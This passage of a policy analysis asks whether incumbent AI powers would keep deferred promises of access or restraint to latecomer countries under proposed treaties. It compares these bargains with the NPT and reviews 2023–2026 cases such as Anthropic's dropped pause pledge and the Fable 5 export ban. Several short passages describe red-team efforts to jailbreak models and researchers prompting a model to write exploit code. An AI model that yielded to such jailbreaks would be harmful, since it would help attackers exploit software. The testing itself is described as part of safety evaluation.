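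O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" goes furthest towards making sharing a duty. The states that gain most from frontier AI would be "obligated to contribute to programs" that spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose from options including subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. They should also have the leading role in specifying what they want. O'Keefe acknowledges that some countries feel the IAEA's similar programmes fell short of their aspirations, and that nobody yet knows what a fair and attractive scheme would look like. But the plan gives no amounts or dates, and neither does Article IV of the NPT.

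Waslekar asks for institutions instead of access. An internationally governed laboratory would work on science, health and climate, and India, Brazil and South Africa would host regional training centres. Once built, the centres would be harder to withdraw than access, because the buildings and staff would be in the latecomers' own countries. Waslekar does not say who would pay for them or by when.

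Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties mostly receive permission to keep buying AI chips, with a presumption of approval, and to keep running existing models under supervision. This permission starts immediately, so parties do not have to wait for a promised benefit. But most countries can already do these things without joining, so the benefit is smaller than it may appear. A party that wants to make its own chips can buy the equipment only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously, after weighing the risk that the party might later leave the agreement.

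Dennis and colleagues raise two further doubts about the value of sharing. Markets might spread AI quickly anyway, in which case incumbents would be offering latecomers something they were about to get. Access to a model also means little to people who are offline, and Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that about a third of the world's population, and 63% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa, were. A promise of access alone would therefore favour the better-connected latecomers, such as India and Brazil, over the poorest ones.

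### Promises to lift the limits

The Secure Chips Agreement offers latecomers the most direct way out of their restrictions. Belfield writes that refusal of chips "does not have to be permanent" and that "if the country comes into compliance, the participating states can reassess". A latecomer could pass the necessary laws, admit inspectors and apply, without waiting for a breakthrough in safety research or for an incumbent to change its conduct.

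The word "can" is weak because it would allow the supplier states to reassess without requiring them to. They would also decide whether to sell. An international agency would judge compliance, which is better than leaving the judgment to the sellers, but Belfield thinks its members would more likely be American allies, without China. A country that met every rule and still received no chips would have nowhere to appeal. Belfield accepts that critics could call the arrangement unfair for the same reasons as the NPT, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as countries that might resent it.

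Belfield's best defence is that the alternative is worse. Export controls already restrict chip sales worldwide and shut China out of the most advanced ones, and the agreement would at least provide a path to loosening them. It would also give buyers some protection from sudden changes in American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups with different access to AI chips. A week before the rule was due to take effect in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal and replace it. A treaty would be harder to rewrite than a regulation, but it would protect buyers only if its commitments were firmer than "can reassess".

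Scher and colleagues intend their much stricter limits to last until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous", which they think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting them:

- a field of alignment research (work on making AI reliably do what people intend) with years of success behind it;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
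- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop more advanced AI.

Governments might add further conditions, such as progress on unemployment or on the concentration of power. Each would be reasonable, but would also give somebody another reason to say that it was too early to lift the ban. The nuclear-weapon states have appealed to "security conditions" in the same way to put off disarmament. The condition about a global project also suggests that latecomers should not expect to regain the freedom to build what they like. Advanced AI might become lawful again only inside one supervised programme, and their share in it would depend on who ran it.

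Other proposals are even vaguer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found suggested thresholds for regulation ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. One proposal would forbid the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Several would have the thresholds revised regularly, in one case at a yearly meeting in Geneva. But the usual reason for revision is progress in algorithms, which would justify lowering a threshold, not raising it.

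Not naming an end date is excusable, because nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, and a limit that expired before the work was done would defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues argue that a five-year pause might be too short, and that leaders could always end a long one early. The drafters of Article VI had less of an excuse, since governments knew how to dismantle a warhead and disagreed mainly about whether to do it. But uncertainty about timing does not justify leaving open what would count as success or who would judge it. Finke's relaxation conditions are an attempt to fill that gap.

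Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any lasting change to the training limits needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in place for everyone, whatever the state of the science. Latecomers would have one protection that the NPT never gave them, because the United States and China would be under the same limits. Companies in both countries would press their governments to raise the limits as soon as it was safe, and possibly sooner.

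NPT+ includes no promise to lift the limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect them to weaken anyway, because companies in the leading states will want to sell to excluded customers, and this pressure grows as the danger seems to recede. Western controls on exports to communist countries gave way to a looser arrangement in this way after the Cold War. Latecomers might get relief in the same way, but exporters would decide when, whether or not the technology had become any safer.

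### The bargains side by side

The table sets the main terms of each outline beside those of Article VI.

| Bargain | What starts at once | What comes in return | When it falls due | Who decides | If it does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article VI of the NPT | Other states renounce nuclear weapons under inspection | Negotiations on disarmament | No date | Each state for itself | No penalty |
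| NPT+ | Great powers deny others the technology | Norms of use; a share of the economic benefits | No date | The great powers | No penalty given |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Only compliant states can import advanced chips | Access to chips | After the buyer complies | An agency on compliance, supplier states on access | No remedy given |
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate frontier AI; outsiders lose access to chips | Models, computing capacity, training or cash | No date or amount | Members, with recipients helping to set terms | Possible expulsion, a weak threat to chip suppliers |
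| Superintelligence draft | All parties stop training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | An end to the limits | When AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous | United States and China, each with a veto | Limits continue for everyone |
| "Inverse" NPT | All developers stay below 10<sup>28</sup> operations | A shared laboratory and regional training centres | No date for either | Not stated | No penalty given |

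NPT+ repeats every omission of Article VI and drops the duty to negotiate. A latecomer would depend entirely on the great powers still wanting to keep it content. Chips for Peace improves on the NPT by making incumbents regulate their own companies from the start, but its promise to share has no amount, date or independent judge, and those are the terms a poor country would need most. The Secure Chips Agreement at least lets a latecomer earn its reward by its own actions, though the sellers can still refuse to sell.

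The superintelligence draft and the "inverse" NPT avoid the NPT's central fault, because the strongest states would accept their limits on the same day as everyone else, though both still defer some promises. Waslekar's laboratory and training centres have no opening date, just as disarmament had no deadline, but a country whose models are far below the cap would lose little if the facilities never opened. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a latecomer would give up much more, and it would have no vote on when the limits ended or on which exceptions the United States and China allowed themselves until then.

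## Whether AI incumbents would have more reason to keep their word

An incumbent has reason to keep a deferred promise if doing so would harm it less than the expected penalty for breaking it. The nuclear-weapon states had much to lose by disarming and little to fear from refusing. AI incumbents could have more reason to keep their word or less, depending on what they promise. They would have reason to sell other countries access to a model, since the sales earn money, but giving up a lead over a rival could harm them more than any penalty latecomers could impose.

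### Sharing that pays for itself

AI companies want foreign customers, which makes sharing the easiest promise for them to keep. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, a leading American developer, at more than $65 billion. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. They need buyers in as many countries as possible to earn that back, so keeping the promise is profitable and they need no threat of a penalty to do it.

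The United States and China also compete for these buyers, so a government that loses access to an American model can look for a Chinese one. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Cloutier and colleagues judge that two of them, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and that the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag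 at about four months. For hacking skills, Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The gap may widen. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a better model's output. All these figures leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

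Even so, an incumbent that refused to share a model would gain an advantage lasting months, whereas a nuclear-weapon state that keeps its arsenal gains one lasting decades. But the short lag also makes some promises to share nearly worthless. A company could easily keep a pledge to hand over each model a year after release, because by then the recipients would probably have had a free equivalent for several months.

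Latecomers need other things more, such as computing power they cannot afford or help in training their own models. Providing these would cost the incumbent money or create competitors, so the profit motive does little to guarantee them. It also gives the incumbent far more reason to keep its word to India, with its huge market, than to Chad.

Paid access also lasts only as long as the supplier allows. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), Miles Brundage suggests making access to new chips and large-scale cloud computing conditional on agreed safety standards. If a country broke them, suppliers could stop exports or deactivate its chips remotely. Brundage intends this as a punishment for proven violations, but the same controls would let a supplier cut off access for any other reason.

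Developers could give up that power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to share a model with other states on their controlled chips so that the developer could neither take it back nor see how those states used it. The chips would still enforce agreed limits. No government can rely on this yet, since the technology may need several more years of development.

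### Restraint and a growing lead

A promise of restraint requires a greater sacrifice, and that sacrifice may grow before the promise falls due. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a related case, in which the United States would promise not to use vastly superior AI to threaten other countries' survival. It describes a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that matters to the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country much richer and stronger, and other governments would have fewer ways to impose one.

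Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incumbent would lose 5 by showing restraint today. If it refused, there would be a 50% chance that others would impose a penalty of 12. The expected penalty of 6 is greater than the loss from restraint, so the incumbent keeps its word. If a growing lead then doubles the loss from restraint to 10 and halves the penalty to 6, the incumbent will break its word even if the penalty is certain.

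Concern for its reputation might not stop an AI incumbent from breaking its word either. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the United States stood to benefit. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply with an AI agreement, but notes that it is most valuable while they still gain from trading with countries that lack advanced AI. Nobody knows whether they would continue to gain from that trade.

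Generosity in the early years would not show latecomers whether a leading state meant to keep its word. Patell and Guest point out that a state planning to exploit its lead later also has strong reason to build goodwill early on, since it needs others to stay calm until then.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes striking the deal early, before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could each agree to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. A country might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. The average share is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one side has won, it no longer needs the guarantee, so the agreement would have to bind it in advance.

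This kind of insurance is useful only between countries that each have a chance of building superintelligence first. Kenya and Chile have almost none, so Washington and Beijing would gain no protection by promising them a share.

How quickly restraint becomes a greater sacrifice for AI incumbents depends partly on whether their leads compound, with better models speeding up work on their successors. So far, open-weight models have not fallen steadily further behind closed ones, and Mozilla finds that the gap resets with every round of releases. But if progress speeds up, the same lag in months can become a much larger difference in ability.

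Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, measured by the time a skilled person would need. These figures fit a doubling of task length every 5.5 months (2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74). If AI sped up research so much that task length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long (2<sup>4.4</sup>). Latecomers only four months behind could then have little to offer incumbents or threaten them with.

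James Fearon, whose work on broken bargains helps explain the NPT's weakness, doubts that a lead in AI would be militarily decisive. In the Perry World House collection, he argues that even an AI as capable as people in every field is unlikely to protect a country from nuclear retaliation or help it take much territory from a nuclear-armed state. If he is right, the United States and China would have less to gain by breaking promises of restraint to each other. Most latecomers have no nuclear deterrent of their own, because they renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

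### Lifting limits and the question of safety

A nuclear state has to give up its weapons to disarm, but a country that lets others train larger AI models keeps its own. Companies that sell chips would even profit if limits on training were lifted. Lifting a limit should therefore be easier than disarming.

Incumbents could also keep their word gradually. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Incumbents would therefore lose only part of their lead with each small rise in a training ceiling, and Finke envisages relaxing limits through a series of such rises. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider the concept unproven.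 If it did, the last steps would be the hardest, as in nuclear disarmament.

Incumbents would, however, have a better excuse for delay than the nuclear-weapon states have had. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a halt on frontier AI until researchers have "justified confidence" that work can resume without a risk of catastrophe, which it says could take decades. After twenty years, latecomers would struggle to tell a government that sincerely believed the evidence was still too weak from one that made the same argument to protect its lead.

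A clearer test would help only partly, because Finke finds that easily checked conditions tend to be worse at capturing the real danger. In one experiment he describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but none did so on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the private test might have lifted its limits too early, while an incumbent could cite the public test for years as a reason to keep testing.

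Interested parties could also manipulate the conditions. AI companies would try to satisfy the wording whether or not their systems were safe, and anyone who benefited from the limits could work to preserve them after the danger passed. If the limits could end only if there were no AI accidents, someone could cause one on purpose to prolong them. If they could end only after a particular country joined a global AI project, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

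Few latecomers could challenge an incumbent's judgment. According to Chatham House, private companies run most technical tests of their own models, and only a handful of public institutes can check the results. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, less than the major companies spend in a week, and a poorer government would have to trust someone else's experts.

Whether the excuse is believable depends on who loses from the delay. If incumbents exempted themselves from the limits, as under the NPT+ proposal, every extra year would preserve their lead without their giving anything up. If everyone faced the same ceiling, the incumbents' companies would lose sales of better models. But the incumbents would keep the chips and models they already had, so even a sacrifice that looked honest might suit them.

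### Who can make the promise

A company that promises to serve a foreign country still has to obey its own government, which can forbid the export. A government that promises access to its companies' models may need new laws to make the companies provide it. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home, and that Washington currently prefers to shield them from any regulation.

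A sincere commitment can also fail because the people who made it may leave office or want different things once they have more power. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. For example, as Finke recounts, the United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it, and then gave notice to leave again four years later. A promise to relax AI limits in ten years would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

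China changes leaders less often, but its promises would be hard to check. Chatham House says Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Latecomers would therefore have to rely on one government that often reverses its commitments and another that will not let outsiders verify its own.

### What latecomers can withhold

The chance that incumbents are penalized for breaking a promise depends on what latecomers can still withhold when it falls due. Researchers have hardly studied this. Belfield writes that the Global South's bargaining power, and the deals it might obtain, need further research. The table gives a rough assessment.

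| What latecomers can withhold | Who has most of it | What would end the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of AI services | Large or rich markets, such as India and the Gulf states | Suppliers stop competing, or no longer need foreign sales |
| Land and electricity for data centres | Countries with spare power | Incumbents build enough capacity at home |
| Minerals | A few exporters | Buyers open other mines or find substitutes |
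| Chips and chip-making machines | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Incumbents learn to make their own |
| Consent to the limits | Every country, but mainly those able to build frontier AI | The country signs and cannot easily leave |

Hosting data centres may give a country less leverage over foreign companies than hosting oil fields did. The non-nuclear-weapon states lost leverage once they had joined the NPT, whereas a host country usually gains it after a foreign company has built something there. In the 1970s, several governments used this leverage to nationalise foreign companies' oil fields. An oil well keeps producing after its foreign owner leaves, but a data centre soon needs new chips, and a supplier that could disable the old ones remotely would have little to fear from nationalisation.

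Countries that make essential equipment, such as the Netherlands, are in a stronger position than countries like Nigeria that do not. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the United States and China on their proposed Executive Council. American policy already works similarly. Chatham House describes Pax Silica, a US-led coalition, as an exchange of economic benefits and supply-chain security, whereas the older transatlantic alliance rested on shared values. Most latecomers have few assets with which to bargain for a place in such arrangements.

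Even the chipmakers' advantage may not last. Horowitz and Kahn say the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. If China builds a complete supply chain, it will need Dutch and Taiwanese firms less, and buyers elsewhere will have another supplier.

Many latecomers are not using the leverage they have. According to Chatham House, countries in the Global South often put access to AI infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of rules of their own. Middle powers are less willing to support strict governance because they worry about losing access. Governments that compete for data centres and chips cannot easily threaten a joint boycott. They could combine their markets in a bloc like the Non-Aligned Movement, but each member would be tempted to make a private deal.

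An ordinary latecomer's most useful leverage is probably its ability to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, and a global agreement could destroy it. Effective limits on frontier AI would require the two countries to co-operate. Once they did, a latecomer that quarrelled with one could no longer count on help from the other, and no new open-weight models above the agreed limit would be released. The rivalry that makes incumbents generous today would therefore end just as latecomers began waiting for them to keep their promises.

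### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Horowitz and Kahn think governments should not base AI policy on nuclear history at all. Besides the difference in how the two technologies gain value, they give two main reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology with most of its uses outside weapons, whereas the bomb dominates the politics of nuclear energy. Suppliers also cannot withhold any ingredient of AI as reliably as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, software spreads by copying, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips.

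They think export controls buy time before competitors catch up but cannot stop AI from spreading. They would rather build on bodies that set common standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union.

These are good arguments against expecting an AI treaty to limit proliferation as well as the NPT has. Open-weight models have since stayed close behind the leading closed models, which supports these arguments, but the pressure on Chinese developers that Ahmed describes suggests that chip controls still have some effect.

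The same arguments are weaker against the warning about deferred promises. If controls on AI largely fail, latecomers will get the technology anyway and will hardly need the incumbents to keep their word. If the controls hold, latecomers will depend on the incumbents much as the non-nuclear-weapon states did. The nuclear experience therefore matters most if an AI agreement succeeds in restricting its members.

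Hatz defends the comparison more broadly. In the 43 works she reviewed, researchers drew on nuclear history for concepts to describe rivalry, examples of what to avoid, and precedents for ambitious proposals. These uses did not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. Differences between the two could also be instructive by showing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Her review shows that nuclear history can serve as a warning, but each warning needs its own support. The case for this one is that one side gives something up first, and nobody can make the other side do its part later. That could happen with software as easily as with warheads. The warning is much weaker where incumbents earn money by keeping a promise, as they do when they sell access.

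The right comparison may also change as an AI model ages. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) suggests that a nuclear-style regime could suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he prefers the way genetic engineering is governed. A frontier model could move from the first group to the second within months, once an open-weight equivalent appears.

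In another RAND study, Hatz reports, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and how restraint would benefit them.

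This agrees with Coe and Vaynman's account of superpower collusion. Carl Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* also describes a "tacit partnership" between the two superpowers, formed as they came to expect many more states to acquire nuclear weapons.

An AI agreement would probably come about in the same way, when it suited Washington and Beijing. Countries that joined later could then win concessions only to the extent that the two powers wanted their consent. In the 1960s the superpowers had strong reason to want other countries to sign. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Japan and Germany. Far fewer countries could build frontier AI alone today. Chatham House reports that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, so they would have less reason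 to offer most other countries concessions for signing.

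## How AI access and restraint promises have been kept so far

A few promises about AI access and restraint have already come due, which gives some evidence of how incumbents behave. That evidence is thin because most of the promises came from companies, and hardly any were offered to latecomers in return for accepting a limit. Most also came due within weeks or months, while a treaty might require latecomers to wait for decades.

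### Voluntary commitments and the pledge to pause

In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers before release, to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

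This method gives a company that did nothing the same low score as one that did the work but didn't disclose it. Companies also have good reason not to publish how they guard their most valuable files, so 17% is probably too low an estimate of their security. But a foreign government relying on these promises, which like Article VI came with no inspectors or penalties, would usually have no better evidence than the researchers had.

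Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

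The argument may be correct, and Scher and colleagues say much the same about a pause by the United States alone. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen the problem when it made the promise. A latecomer could expect the same argument from any incumbent whose promise of restraint did not depend on its rivals' restraint.

### The American chip tiers

The American chip rule of January 2025 contained the clearest offer by a government to loosen limits on latecomers. According to a White House fact sheet, eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them. Most other countries faced a limit of about 50,000 chips for ordinary buyers, but a government could double its limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's.

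A country could meet this condition for relaxation through its own efforts, much as it could under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. No country had time to benefit from it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In June 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* still described the rule as one that the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce.

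Most countries probably benefited overall from the removal of the ceiling, although they also lost the promise to raise it, which had given them a published route to more chips. The administration then negotiated with buyers individually, beginning with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. It also created the American AI Exports Program, which offers allies packages of chips, data storage, models and security software. The International Trade Administration invited industry consortia to propose such packages from April 2026. A country may do well under this arrangement, but it cannot earn a quota by meeting stated terms.

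### The release of a restricted model

Companies have more often promised to widen access to models they first held back. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, partly because it feared people would use it for disinformation. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, nine months after the first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats this staged release as the precedent for today's restrictions.

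On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its "eventual goal" was to let its users deploy models of this class at scale. The company said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less risky model. It gave no date, did not say how good the safeguards had to be, and named no one outside the company to judge them.

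Despite these gaps, Anthropic acted in only nine weeks, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and saying its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners on the same day with fewer restrictions. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking and for most requests about biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model.

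The company's evidence included more than 1,000 hours of testing in which paid outsiders looked for a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour) and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards one in a short trial. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that the public release came less than three months after the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

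Anthropic set the condition, decided it had met that condition, and earned money from the decision. This made a quick release more likely but gave outsiders a reason to doubt the decision. The American government acted on such a doubt three days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

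The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. As in the experiment Finke describes, outsiders had found a weakness soon after release, but this one was much narrower. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

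That account comes from a company defending its product. Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists two rival theories about the order. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued a quarrel over the limits Anthropic had tried to place on the Pentagon's use of its models. None of the three explanations involves a broken promise by the foreign customers who lost access.

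The order also surprised lawyers. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Foreign buyers who had studied the rules would therefore have had little reason to expect a cut-off. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

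On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

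*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the ban was hard to sustain because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered similar abilities throughout. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) adds that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

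Competition probably shortened the ban, but so did Americans' loss of access to the models. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the government could have kept foreigners out with much less harm to American companies. Foreign users were lucky that the ban aimed at them also affected Americans, whom the government had more reason to please.

### Who regained access first

Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations first, after the approval of 26 June. On 30 June it was still working with the government on access for foreign partners. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that even during the ban, some early testers, such as the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access.

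In June, Anthropic promised ENISA access to Mythos 5. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency received it in September, about three months later. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. Anthropic had kept its promise, but the agency still had an older version than the model's best-placed users. Three months is a long time for defenders, because attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime.

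Ordinary customers fared better. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected high demand and warned that it would remove the model from subscription plans on 23 June, then restore it when it had enough computing capacity. From 20 July it included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans, up to half of their usage limits. Cheaper plans received a one-time credit instead. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the decision to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from a Chinese Kimi model, because subscribers would not keep paying for a plan without the company's best model. This fits the expectation that incumbents keep promises to share when sharing benefits them.

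OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer the model only to government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI promised wider availability within weeks, and by mid-July it was using the model to compete for Anthropic's subscribers.

### Conclusions drawn abroad

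The ban began three days before leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met in Evian, France. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be wrong to accept the situation rather than "build out and diversify". Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, report that he linked the episode to Canada's wider effort to depend less on American trade.

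Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition of the dangers of frontier AI but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He asked the United States to share its best models with other democracies and promised more money for French AI in case it did not. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

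G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American AI models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman, told Euronews, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for science and technology, wanted partners to help set the controls instead of having them imposed.

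None of this gave the allies much leverage. The EU had been preparing to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, when the ban began. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU signed in late June, while its access was still restricted. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again. If the EU, with its large market, would not withhold its signature over the ban, a smaller latecomer probably could not either.

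The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from an advisory body, called the suspension the first real use of a "kill switch" on frontier models. It warned that AI might become a scarce resource controlled by a few, which would particularly harm Europe and other middle powers. It added that data centres on French soil, a common remedy, might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop an American company from switching off a model that runs in them.

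Froman compared American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. He expected other countries to choose between American models they could lose at any time and open models, mostly Chinese, that are slightly behind. RUSI's commentary likewise predicts that countries in the Global South will rely more on open models and on regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia.

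These predictions were made in the heat of the dispute, and some of the policies that people cite as responses were already under way. The European Commission, for example, had announced its plans for more home-grown technology before the ban. Still, like non-nuclear states, the governments objected above all to a privileged country's power to decide alone. The allies' position differs because they had not given up building frontier AI in return for access. They could still try to build it, as France said it would, whereas a treaty might forbid that.

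### The cases scored

The table scores each promise by what its maker did. The time runs from the promise to its fulfilment or withdrawal.

| Promise | Made by | Condition | What happened | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release GPT-2 in stages | OpenAI, 2019 | Time to assess misuse | Full model published | 9 months | Kept |
| Eight safety commitments | 16 companies, 2023–24 | None | Average score of 53% | Scored in 2025 | Partly kept, on public evidence |
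| Pause training | Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards fall behind | Commitment dropped | 29 months | Withdrawn |
| Double a country's chip ceiling | US government, 2025 | Closer security alignment | Rule abandoned before it applied | 4 months | Withdrawn |
| Release Mythos-class models widely | Anthropic, April 2026 | Better safeguards | Fable 5 released, then banned for 18 days | 9 weeks | Kept, but interrupted by the government |
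| Return Fable 5 to subscriptions | Anthropic, June 2026 | Enough computing capacity | Included in the dearer plans | 6 weeks | Partly kept |
| Give ENISA access to Mythos 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Not public | Access given, but not to Mythos 5.1 | 3 months | Kept late |
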